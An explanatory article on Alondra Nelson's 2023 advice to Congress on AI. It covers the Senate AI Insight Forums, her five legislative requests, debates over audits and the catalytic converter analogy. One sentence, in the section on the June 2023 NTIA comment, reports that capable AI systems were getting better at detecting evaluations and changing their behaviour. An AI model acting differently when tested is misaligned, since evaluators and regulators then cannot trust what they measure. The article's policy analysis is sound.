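# Alondra Nelson's advice to Congress on artificial intelligence

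## What were the Senate AI Insight Forums, and what was Nelson's part in them?

Alondra Nelson is an American sociologist who for most of 2022 ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology. In October 2023, eight months after leaving government, she took part in a closed Senate meeting, the second of nine AI Insight Forums, and submitted a four-page statement urging Congress to pass laws on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the forums with three colleagues between September and December 2023 so that senators could hear from outside experts before drafting legislation.

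Nelson joined OSTP in 2021 as deputy director for science and society, and was its acting head from February to October 2022, when Arati Prabhakar became permanent director. She left the White House in February 2023 and returned to her chair at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Former Top White House Technology Official Talks AI at UVA*. She also became a fellow of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington.

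Her best-known work in government is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022. Nelson led the team that wrote it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Alondra Nelson*. The Blueprint sets out five protections for people whose rights, opportunities or access to essential services depend on an automated system:

- The system should be safe, and it should work.
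- It should not engage in algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment because of a trait such as race, sex or disability.
- People should have privacy and some say over how others use their data.
- They should know when an automated system is in use, and get an explanation of how it affects them.
- They should be able to opt out where that is appropriate, and to reach a human being who can put mistakes right.

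A case from Michigan illustrates what the drafters had in mind. A state computer system called MiDAS wrongly classed up to 40,000 people's unemployment insurance claims as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and seized money from bank accounts, and some of the people it accused went bankrupt. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, described the case to senators in March 2023. Her testimony is printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). If Michigan had followed the Blueprint's principles, it would have tested the system first, told claimants that software was evaluating their claims, and let them appeal to a person.

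But the Blueprint was not legally binding, because OSTP is an advisory office with no power to regulate companies and Congress had not given the document legal force. Older laws on discrimination and consumer protection still applied to automated decisions, but a company could not be sued or fined for ignoring the Blueprint itself. At the same March hearing, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped develop the Blueprint at OSTP, listed guardrails that match its five protections. He told the senators that Congress should "enshrine these ideas in legislation", for private companies as well as for government.

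### How the forums worked

Schumer hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. By their count, more than 150 experts took part in the forums, which opened with a general session on 13 September 2023. Later sessions covered, in order, innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk (including "doomsday scenarios"), and national security. The group published its conclusions as a policy roadmap in May 2024.

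The hosts moderated the forums. Other senators and their staff could attend, but the press and the public could not. Schumer's office later posted the written statements that participants had submitted, including Nelson's, on pages such as *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. There is no public transcript to compare the statements with.

The Senate usually takes outside advice at committee hearings, which work quite differently from the forums and have fewer witnesses. Wagstaff (2025), in a talk on AI and Congress, compared the three or so witnesses at an ordinary hearing with the 20 or more experts at a forum, though some forums were smaller (the one on the workforce had 15). The March 2023 hearing followed the usual pattern. Venkatasubramanian testified alongside Reeve Givens and Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research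 institute. Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, had all three swear to tell the truth. Each gave a short opening statement, and then the questions began.

Peters asked Venkatasubramanian what goes wrong when nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its results. Venkatasubramanian gave the example of a faulty system that reads tissue scans. It might clear a patient who has cancer or send a healthy one for harmful treatment, and doctors could not tell that it had failed without some insight into how it works. The Government Publishing Office printed the whole session, so anyone can read the exchange word for word. In the same volume, Senator Ron Johnson complains that Peters refused to let the psychologist Jordan Peterson testify by video, and announces that Republicans will stay away.

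Venkatasubramanian and Reeve Givens returned in October for the forum that Nelson attended. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, his text for that day, Venkatasubramanian (2023) thanks the senators for inviting him "to testify", but the forum was not a hearing and its participants did not give sworn testimony.

### The argument over closed doors

Criticism began before the first forum met. Its guest list included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of several other large technology companies. In a Fortune column, *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, Lazzaro (2023) reported complaints that the Senate was consulting the people who stood to profit. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Lazzaro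 also wrote that the meetings were "considered classified", but she seems to have confused them with a separate briefing for senators earlier that year, which the hosts' roadmap describes as classified. The roadmap does not describe the forums that way.

More than 65 senators came to the first session, but they could not ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, called closed-door sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law and asked why even the press had to stay outside. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account for the news site Tech Policy Press, collected her remarks and those of journalists, some of whom dismissed the event as scripted theatre.

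The hosts wrote in the roadmap that they chose the format because AI does not fall under any single Senate committee and because they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who rarely meet, with experts free to challenge one another. They also presented the forums as an addition to hearings. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer promised that once senators had listened and learned, "we will rely on our committees to lead the way". Three Senate committees or subcommittees held public hearings on AI in the week of the first forum.

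It is hard to judge from outside how much the forums' privacy encouraged candour. People who attended the fourth forum told Miller that the looser format let participants speak more freely than at a hearing. They also said that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, was among those who got a notable share of the time. Others at that session felt rushed, with two hours for sixteen people. The complaint about secrecy applied to all nine forums, but the complaint about who attended fits some better than others. About 60 per cent of those at the first were prominent figures from technology companies. The fourth was more evenly balanced, but Miller judged the last, on national security, perhaps the least balanced of the nine, with only two civil society groups and one trade union among its 21 participants.

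### The forum of 24 October 2023

Nelson's forum met in the Russell Senate Office Building and lasted three hours, half the time allotted to the first. It drew "far less fanfare and press attention", according to Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023). A reporter saw Warren and J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, go in. The topic was innovation, which participants took to include research money, immigration of skilled workers and, FedScoop reported, common ground on safeguards.

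The official list has 21 names. Eight of them ran, had founded or invested in companies:

- Marc Andreessen, John Doerr and Steve Case, all investors
- Patrick Collison of the payments firm Stripe
- Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which builds language models
- Manish Bhatia of the chipmaker Micron
- Evan Smith of Altana Technologies
- Sean McClain of AbSci

Six came from universities or research institutes: Nelson, Venkatasubramanian, the economist Tyler Cowen, the former MIT president Rafael Reif, and two professors, Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon and Kofi Nyarko of Morgan State. The other seven led or represented a wide range of organisations. Reeve Givens represented the Center for Democracy and Technology, Derrick Johnson the civil rights group NAACP, and Amanda Ballantyne the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. Max Tegmark came from the Future of Life Institute,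 which had called that spring for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Stella Biderman runs EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. The last two were Austin Carson of SeedAI and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project.

This group was broader than the first, but the film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 people who had attended the forums so far, the president of the Writers Guild, was an artist. The three-hour session also left an average of less than nine minutes for each of the 21 experts, even if the senators said nothing.

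Schumer opened by recalling that everyone at the first forum had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. TIME reported that he then asked for a show of hands on significant federal funding. The figure under discussion was $32 billion a year for non-defence research, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had created, recommended in 2021.

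Accounts of the experts' response differ slightly, even among Schumer's own. In *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum*, he said "almost all" of them had called for sustained federal investment. A day later, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he said there was "universal agreement" that Congress should invest significant resources, and that "just about everybody" saw $32 billion as a minimum. According to the later roadmap, all of the attendees had agreed on at least the commission's figures, which rise from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $32 billion from 2026. Perhaps everyone accepted the principle and a few objected to the amount. Without a printed record to check, the show of hands is poor evidence of what any one participant thought about the amount, and Nelson's written statement does not mention a figure.

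Participants agreed on funding but not on regulation. Reeve Givens told Miller that the tension was "very visible in the room", though she did not think it was insurmountable.

### Nelson's objection to two kinds of innovation

Schumer had organised the day around a distinction he had introduced in September between "transformational" and "sustainable" innovation. Transformational innovation meant new cures, better education, stronger national security and a safer food supply. Sustainable innovation meant limiting AI's harms, including job loss and racial and gender bias, through safeguards and tools that make systems more accountable. In his floor speech, he said that private companies already do the first kind well, with some help from government, but that "only the government can provide the guardrails" for the second.

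Nelson was not persuaded, telling Tech Policy Press that "we need all the innovation to be transformational" because "the status quo is not sustainable". She asked how government could steer investment and incentives towards "responsible, equitable AI" that helps with climate change and unequal health care, and said the word "transformational" needed much more detail.

The disagreement is partly about wording, since Schumer had always said that the country needed both kinds, and that AI without safeguards could undermine innovation altogether. But they also differed over the role of fairness. Schumer's scheme places it mostly with the guardrails, which limit the damage new technology does. Nelson wanted it among the goals that decide which technology gets built and what public money pays for, and her written statement likewise rejects what it calls "a false choice between innovation and social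 benefit". However, she made the remark to a reporter, so it does not establish what she told the senators.

### Her documented appearances before Congress

The roadmap's appendix names the participants in all nine forums, and Nelson appears only under 24 October. Miller's separately compiled lists, which cover the second forum onward, agree. Second invitations were unusual, but at least five people appear in the appendix twice, including Ballantyne and Bajraktari, who attended the same session as Nelson.

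The only text on AI that Nelson is known to have given Congress since leaving the White House is her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (2023). No record was found of her testifying on AI at a committee hearing, submitting a statement for a hearing record or giving a briefing in that time. This does not rule out private contact, since conversations with members or their staff seldom leave a public trace, and the Policing Project's short biography, *Alondra Nelson*, describes her as giving guidance to legislators among others. A week after the forum, she and more than 1,700 other people signed a Mozilla Foundation open letter in favour of openness in AI, but that was a public petition, not an appearance before Congress.

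## What did Nelson ask Congress to do?

Nelson asked for laws on five subjects: personal data, risk assessment and audits, consumer protection, algorithmic discrimination, and competition among AI companies. She makes these requests in one paragraph near the end of her four-page statement. Before that, she describes the harm AI is already doing, blames part of it on missing rules, and lists principles she thinks most people agree on.

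### Present harms and missing rules

Nelson begins with a forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs, but might also create others and raise global output by 7 per cent. She then writes that AI systems have displaced workers, spread libel and misinformation, led to the wrongful imprisonment of parents, and denied people mortgages. She says they also worsen discrimination and threaten elections and national security. She accepts that some of these harms may get worse, but bases her argument on those that have already happened.

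Nelson names no victim, company or court case in her statement. One of its five footnotes gives the source of the jobs forecast, one links to the Blueprint, and three concern older environmental and aviation rules. Her line about imprisonment probably refers to arrests based on faulty facial recognition. Six months earlier, she had mentioned "false arrest and imprisonment" and discrimination in housing and medicine in *AI Is Having a Moment*, a Center for American Progress column. It is less clear which mortgage refusals she had in mind.

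She next claims that nobody knows what to expect until Congress gives clear guidance. Small businesses are cautious, industry is confused, researchers do not know where to focus their work, and the public does not know "what they can demand of these systems". She concludes that the lack of regulation is "actually handcuffing innovation", and cites catalytic converters and quieter aircraft as inventions that regulation encouraged.

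Nelson acknowledged that existing laws already applied to some uses of AI. In the statement, she credited federal agencies with using tools "already on the books". In her April column, she gave the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had made clear that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 applies to automated hiring software. She was mainly urging officials to use the powers they had in April, but by October she was asking Congress to fill what she called the "great remaining gaps".

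### Seven points of agreement

Nelson lists seven points on which she sees a "burgeoning consensus" in Congress, civil society and industry. Five come from the Blueprint, but two of those offer less than the originals.

| Blueprint, October 2022 | Nelson's list, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Systems that are safe and that work | AI that is "safe and effective for everyone" |
| No algorithmic discrimination | Protection from "all forms of discrimination by AI" |
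| Privacy, and some say over how others use one's data | Data privacy protections |
| Notice that a system is in use, and an explanation of how it affects people | Notice, "at a minimum" |
| Opting out where appropriate, and a human being who can put mistakes right | Freedom to opt out |
| No counterpart | AI that works for national security, "not against it" |
| No counterpart | American leadership in setting international standards |

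Nelson's request to Congress no longer includes the right to an explanation or access to a human being. These were the protections that the people wrongly accused of fraud in Michigan needed most. Notice alone would not have told them why the software had flagged them, and nobody can realistically opt out of a fraud check.

Nelson does not say why she shortened the list. Her April column had already condensed the Blueprint, but it kept insight into "when and how" systems are in use and "viable alternatives" for those who opt out. The October list consists of things she believed everyone accepted, and the words "at a minimum" suggest that she saw notice as a floor, so she may have cut the Blueprint down to its least disputed parts. The two additions would have suited a bipartisan audience of senators, who already saw security and competition with other countries as reasons to act on AI.

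Nelson's five requests only partly match the seven points of agreement. She does not ask for notice or opting out by name, although a law on transparency could include them. She makes no request about national security or international standards. She does ask Congress to act on competition, which she did not list as a point of agreement.

### The five requests and a refused mortgage

Nelson made each request in a single sentence and drafted no laws, so the laws described below are examples of what would meet each request. The examples use a hypothetical case in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage after software from an outside supplier has scored her application.

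Nelson first asks for legislation that "protects and sets terms of use for our data". Such a law would set limits on what data companies may collect, what they may use it for, how long they may keep it and to whom they may sell it. It would probably also let people see and correct their data. The law might forbid using the applicant's shopping or location records in the score. If it didn't, the applicant could at least find out that the records were wrong.

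Second, Nelson asked for accountability and transparency, through "risk assessment tools and auditing frameworks". In a risk assessment, the bank would try to work out, before using the software, whom it might wrongly turn down and how often. An AI audit is a structured check of a system, or of the organisation using it, against stated criteria. An auditor might submit pairs of invented applications with the same income and debts but different signs of race, and see whether the scores differ. These checks would not get the woman her loan, but they could give her lawyer or a regulator evidence that no single applicant could gather.

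Nelson also wants "basic consumer protections and a duty of care". A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. If the supplier knew that its software misread the income of people with two part-time jobs and kept selling it, that would be a fairly clear breach. If the supplier did not know, a court would have to decide whether reasonable testing would have exposed the fault. Unlike a law against discrimination, the duty would help the applicant even if her race and sex had nothing to do with the refusal.

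Mortgage applicants already have more legal protection against discrimination than most people affected by AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and certain other traits, and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. A new law could also apply to the company that supplies the bank's software, and could extend similar protection to areas where existing rules are weaker. Nelson's wording covers unjust "practices and outcomes", which suggests she wanted to include software that unjustifiably rejects more Black applicants, even if nobody designed it to.

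The last request, for "a more even playing field", would help the applicant only indirectly. If most banks buy their scores from one supplier, the fault that leads the first bank to reject her will lead the second to reject her too. With several suppliers, she has a better chance of getting a loan. Nelson says that the same large companies should not dominate the future and that new ones should be able to emerge, but she does not specify how Congress should achieve this. It could tighten merger rules, for instance, or pay for computing power that smaller firms can use.

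### What the requests leave open

Nelson does not name a regulator in her statement, so the refused applicant would not know from her five sentences where to complain. She also does not propose penalties or specify whether people could sue, whether the bank or the supplier would owe the duty of care, or which AI systems the laws would cover.

The wording on audits is especially loose. Nelson asks for laws that "ensure" accountability, which sounds compulsory, but the laws would do this by "authorizing or funding" tools and frameworks. Congress could meet that request by paying a federal agency to write an auditing guide that banks could ignore. Even compulsory audits might achieve little if a bank could assess itself. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that an "audit" in law can be anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent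 outsiders with access to the data.

Nelson wrote her four-page statement for a meeting about principles, not as draft legislation, and she says in it that people may disagree "on a specific policy lever". Four months earlier, in June 2023, she and 20 others, all acting in a personal capacity, had signed much more detailed proposals, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023). The group met under the auspices of the Institute for Advanced Study. NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy.

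The signatories wanted companies to evaluate their systems both before and after release, and to publish relevant results, including failures. They asked the government to:

- mandate access for auditors to relevant parts of AI systems in high-stakes areas
- look hard at "no audit" clauses, which companies put in their terms of use to keep researchers out
- consider legal protection for researchers who audit in good faith
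- consider a board to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of public companies

They also suggested that professional auditors might have to report to regulators, and that companies might have to respond within a set time. These details would matter more to the mortgage applicant than the general word "accountability", because an auditor could examine the scoring system and the bank could not ignore the report.

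The comment also leaves open whether evaluations should be mandatory, since it says that policy should "encourage or require" them. It acknowledges that the market for AI auditors was at an early stage and that existing methods could not give credible assurance in many settings. It adds that highly capable systems were already becoming better at detecting what an evaluation was for and changing their behaviour.

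### Her later view of audits

Nelson returned to the subject in *Auditing AI*, a short guide published in April 2026 that she wrote with ten computer scientists, lawyers, journalists and social scientists. Her co-author Matias (2026) wrote in *Book* that it was for leaders, officials, journalists and anyone else who needs to know whether software is doing what they expect. In *Auditing AI Book Released*, the University of Michigan's ESC Center, which commissioned the guide, describes the aim as convincing readers that AI systems should face robust audits. Its examples include false arrests after facial recognition misidentified people with dark skin, and hiring software that prefers men.

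In one of the book's older cases, rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from the results of SABRE, a booking system built by American Airlines, and collected data on the pattern, as co-author Danaé Metaxa recounts in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated in 1983. American's president replied that favouring its own flights was the whole point of building the system, and the board eventually banned the practice. The rivals' evidence would have been much less useful without a body that could act on it, and Nelson's Senate statement does not identify such a body for AI.

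A second case is LYFT, a scoring system for deciding which patients should get kidney transplants first. According to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), an academic network's review of the book, auditors measured how the system's results differed by age, gender, geography and race. Their findings forced an argument about who should get the chance to live longer. An audit could measure the differences, but people still had to decide which were fair.

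Nelson said in an earlier podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Alondra Nelson, Biden's Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, that auditors have to begin by asking what the owner wants from a system, and that owners are often vague about it. A bank might want fewer defaults, more approved loans or equal treatment of different groups, and a score that serves one of these aims may fail another.

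She also said the book could have been called "auditing as a way of life", because the work "never stops". Training data and settings change, sometimes daily. If the bank's software passed an audit in January and the supplier retrained it in June, the January result may not hold for the version that refused the applicant. A single audit before release, or a framework that Congress funds only once, would fall well short of the continuous auditing she described.

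Nelson was again less definite about whether audits should be compulsory, and she has not herself called for a government mandate, in 2023 or since. In the interview she described auditing as a "normative best practice" for companies, and one that communities can ask for, and compared it to going to the gym. Metaxa went further and said the co-authors hope regulators might one day make companies cooperate with auditors and hand over data. At present most AI auditors work from outside, without the company's consent, and have to infer how a system works from its output. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a Harvard law journal, call for government-mandated audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight.

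### The government's own use of AI

In her statement, Nelson makes no request about the government's own use of AI. A general ban on algorithmic discrimination might cover public bodies, but she does not mention benefits offices, police forces or federal agencies as users of AI.

Outside the Senate, Nelson was pressing in April 2023 for an executive order to give the Blueprint some force, according to Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023). Her think tank, the Center for American Progress, wanted the order to require federal agencies to follow the Blueprint when they used AI, according to its *CAP Report Calls on Biden to Issue Executive Order*. Adam Conner, the think tank's vice president for technology policy, wrote the underlying report, so its details do not necessarily reflect Nelson's views.

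The working group's June comment is better evidence because Nelson signed it. It recommended that the government consider hiring an independent evaluator whenever it buys an AI system, a method the Defense Department had already developed. It also suggested that agencies explore making certification a condition of some contracts.

Six days after the forum, as President Biden prepared to sign an executive order on AI, the Center for American Progress published Nelson's response. She said it was important that transparency "starts with the government's acknowledgement of its own use of these tools". She added that only Congress could put some guardrails in place, including privacy protections.

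This division of labour may explain why Nelson left the subject out of her Senate statement, though she did not give it as her reason. A president can set rules for federal agencies through the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) without a new law, but cannot write a general privacy law for private companies. On 1 November 2023, eight days after the forum, OMB published draft rules on agencies' use of AI, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

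She welcomed the final version in March 2024. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Praises OMB Guidance for Agencies on Use of AI*, she said that the administration had turned the Blueprint "into a foundation" and that the country was "holding itself to a higher standard". Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, also find that the Blueprint contributed directly to the rules, but Sorelle Friedler signed the June 2023 comment with Nelson, so she is not a detached observer.

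### Voluntary commitments

Nelson's statement does not mention the non-binding safety pledges that fifteen AI companies had made to the White House that year. Seven companies made theirs in July, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the other eight on 12 September, six weeks before the forum. There is no known public comment by Nelson on these pledges, so her position has to be inferred from what she said about company accountability before them and about a different voluntary scheme three years later.

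In her April 2023 column, Nelson asked for "real accountability from companies", including openness about their training data and how they collect it. Her colleagues, with whom she may well have agreed, were blunter. Conner warned against "another age of self-regulation", and the think tank, in a comment to NTIA, called industry's existing measures an insufficient "sparse patchwork". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites this alongside OpenAI's view that voluntary commitments should be enough on some issues, such as testing before release.

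By March 2024, Nelson's AI Policy and Governance Working Group was calling for "mandated developer disclosure" about powerful models whose internal settings anyone can download. Its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024), which made that call, also proposed that AI systems the government buys might have to undergo independent evaluation.

Nelson made her most direct remarks on a voluntary scheme in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order asking companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In an NPR interview (Central Florida Public Media, *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review*, 2026), she called the order "a move in the right direction" and an important first step. She said the Biden administration had set up the same sort of preview at the US AI Safety Institute.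 But she stressed that the order was "not regulation" and was "all voluntary", so the government would rely on companies to hand over the models the companies themselves considered most risky.

She also doubted how much the order would change. Two months earlier, Anthropic had voluntarily held back a wide release of Claude Mythos, a model that could rapidly find security flaws in software. Nelson credited the company for this and said it was not clear that a government preview would work any differently. She regretted that the results of the government's classified tests would not reach the public "even at a high level". In the comment she signed in June 2023, she had asked for evaluation results to be made public.

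## Does her case for regulation hold up, and who disagreed?

Nelson's historical argument holds for some kinds of regulation, but only part of it applies to AI. She wrote that "regulation often spurs true innovation" and cited catalytic converters under the Clean Air Act, modern wastewater treatment under the Clean Water Act, and quieter planes under federal aviation rules. The catalytic converter is her best example, and she used it again in 2025.

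### The catalytic converter

In 1970 Congress told carmakers to cut emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975. The 1975 limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide a mile, according to *Milestones*, an archived page of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A limit of 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides was to follow in 1976. Typical new cars in the early 1950s had emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide a mile, according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*.

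Carmakers did not yet have the technology to meet these limits. Ann Johnson, in Equitable Growth (2016), describes the Act as probably the most famous American example of "technology-forcing" legislation, which sets a target that industry cannot yet reach and leaves it to find a way. Congress allowed the head of the EPA to suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them, and the agency held hearings between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to do so. It had trouble finding out what was possible, partly because a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emissions since 1969, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*.

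The first catalytic converters appeared in 1975. Exhaust passes over a metal coating that helps turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so unleaded petrol came in the same year.

In 1977, however, at the carmakers' request, Congress put off the hydrocarbon limit again, to 1980, and the other two to 1981. It also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile, according to AutoInformed's *Earth Day Milestones*. New cars met the amended standards in 1981, mostly with "three-way" converters that also break down nitrogen oxides. Catalyst manufacturers, rather than carmakers, led the development of the core technology.

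The rules forced almost every carmaker to install costly new equipment in 1975 and again around 1980. But three-way converters let cars meet strict limits with better fuel economy and performance than most alternatives. The law professor Ann Carlson writes in Resilience's *How California's war on smog ... made everyone's air cleaner* (2026) that cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970. She gives much of the credit to California, which used its power to set stricter rules than the federal government's.

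Manheim (2023) argues in *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* that the 1970 law changed how Congress writes laws, with unintended harm to federal government and environmental management. But Nelson's claim was fairly modest, that the Act encouraged "the manufacture and use" of catalytic converters, and history supports it. The Act gave carmakers a numerical limit and a deadline that an agency could refuse to extend, but Nelson's own requests to Congress include none of these.

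### Whether regulation usually has this effect

Economists call the general idea the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, who argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules can push firms to innovate. In its weak version, regulation leads to more innovation, while in its strong version, that innovation also more than covers the cost of complying and firms become more competitive.

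Stefan Ambec and three fellow economists reviewed two decades of research in 2013 and found fairly clear support for the weak version and mixed evidence for the strong one. Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb pooled 103 studies of the strong version in 2018, and the most common result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. American carmakers did better than that, becoming more innovative relative to their foreign rivals under the emissions rules.

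Nelson's "often" is therefore reasonable for environmental rules, as long as innovation means new technology and not higher profits. Such rules can also cost less than forecast. EPA notes that some of its air pollution programmes did, partly because forecasters could not foresee new technology.

But a rule that puts engineers to work on exhaust takes them away from other projects, and few studies can count the products that never get built as a result. Nelson partly avoids this problem by defining "true innovation" as innovation "for the betterment of society". Under that definition, a rule that moves engineers from a profitable product to a socially useful one is a success, though an investor might count it as a loss.

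### Fairness is harder to measure than exhaust

An inspector can measure a car's carbon monoxide emissions and compare them with the legal limit, but there is no equivalent number for fairness. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for mortgages, and the bank knows that 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. If it lends to exactly those people, it refuses no reliable borrower, but it approves 80 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other. If a regulator requires it to approve 70 per cent of each, the bank has to turn away ten reliable borrowers from the first group and lend to ten people in the second who will default. Each policy is fair by one definition and unfair by another, so Congress would have to choose a definition before anyone could test for compliance.

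Even Reeve Givens (2023), an ally of Nelson's, acknowledged the difficulty in *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, asking Congress to fund research on the "hard challenges involved in measuring and mitigating bias". Safety raises a similar problem for general-purpose AI, because a chatbot can fail in far more ways than a car's exhaust system. The analogy with car emissions works better for narrow tasks. For instance, Congress could set a maximum false-match rate for facial recognition software and a deadline for meeting it, much as it did for carbon monoxide.

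Regulation might also help innovation by giving customers confidence. Reeve Givens described a small business owner who is considering an automated hiring tool but cannot tell whether it discriminates. Nelson made a similar point about cautious small businesses. This argument requires only a standard that buyers trust, not an invention like the catalytic converter. It is plausible, but neither statement includes evidence that businesses bought more AI after a government regulated it.

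Nelson defended her position again in February 2025, in a speech to leaders at the Élysée Palace during the Paris AI summit. In the speech, *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), she called the supposed trade-offs between safety and progress, and between rights and innovation, "a false choice". She again cited catalytic converters and aviation rules, but did not address the problem of measurement. She also added an example from AI itself, saying that research on aligning AI with human values had produced "sharper methods and better models". That is a good reason to think safety work can improve a product, though it concerns research, not regulation.

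### Two supporting claims

Nelson's statement opens with a forecast of 300 million jobs replaced, which is stronger than what Goldman Sachs' economists wrote. The bank's *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* estimates that AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation". The economists estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which came to 18 per cent of all work worldwide, and converted the total into full-time jobs. If AI could do a third of the work of each of three accountants, that would count as one job, even if all three stayed employed.

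In the bank's full report of March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues also estimate roughly how AI would affect jobs in the United States. They assume that AI would probably replace workers only in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks. On that assumption, it would replace 7 per cent of current employment, complement 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. Nelson's word "replaced" was wrong, though she did not hide the more hopeful side of the forecast.

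A bigger problem with her claim about health research is that she cites the ARPA-H Act, which did not become law under that name. She wrote that "we passed" the act in 2022, and that the agency it created, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), shows how guardrails can stimulate fair innovation. The agency pays for risky medical research that might lead to breakthroughs. The House passed a bill called the ARPA-H Act in June 2022. Congress had already given the agency $1 billion in March, and formally authorised it that December through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, part of a large spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023).

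The name is a small slip, but the example does not support her argument. ARPA-H funds research and does not regulate it. Congress freed the agency from some ordinary rules, giving it flexible hiring powers and exempting its projects from the scientific peer review that the National Institutes of Health normally requires. ARPA-H had also announced its first funding opportunities only in late 2022 and early 2023, too recently to prove much by October. If it succeeds, it will be better evidence for public money and fewer procedures than for guardrails.

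### How far the consensus went

Nelson claimed agreement on principles, not on particular laws, and some evidence from the forum supports her. Venkatasubramanian told Henshall (2023), who covered the event for TIME, that he was "pleasantly surprised" by how many business people argued forcefully for regulation. But other participants disagreed on basic questions, including whether AI needed its own new rules at all.

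Reeve Givens's position was closest to Nelson's. She too saw a "helpful convergence", which she found in the Blueprint and in a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither document is binding, so a company could endorse both and still oppose a law. Reeve Givens's list kept the explanations and human alternatives that Nelson's left out. She was also firmer on audits. She wanted Congress to require ongoing audits and not let companies certify themselves against vague standards.

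Derrick Johnson of the NAACP also wanted federal oversight and regular audits, with third-party checks. Unlike Nelson, he did not argue that rules help innovation. He wrote that innovation had brought opportunity and convenience, but had also driven racial division, concentrated wealth and eroded privacy. One of his examples was the FBI's fingerprint database, which is widely used in background checks. It includes people who were arrested but never convicted, and it overrepresents Black men. Johnson's argument for correcting such data would hold even if the corrections slowed innovation, so it is less vulnerable than Nelson's to the evidence on the Porter hypothesis.

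The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed much more. Schumer's office did not post his statement, but Cowen (2023) outlined in a newspaper column what he had told the senators. He thought the government should not, for the moment, regulate or license AI services "as entities unto themselves". He wanted existing regulators to update their own rules instead, so that health authorities, for example, would deal with AI that gives medical advice. This overlaps with Nelson's call to clarify existing laws. Cowen also wanted more research funding on the model of DARPA, the defence agency that inspired ARPA-H.

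Cowen and Nelson disagree about who should be responsible for harm. If an AI system gives better diagnoses than human doctors but still makes mistakes, Cowen would prefer a "user beware" approach, as with medical advice found through Google, though he said the question needed more thought. The patient would then usually bear the loss. Nelson asked for a duty of care, which might give a patient a claim against the company if it should have foreseen the mistake that harmed them. Cowen's approach could bring useful tools to people sooner, but it works badly for people who can't choose whether the software is used, such as mortgage applicants scored by a bank's system.

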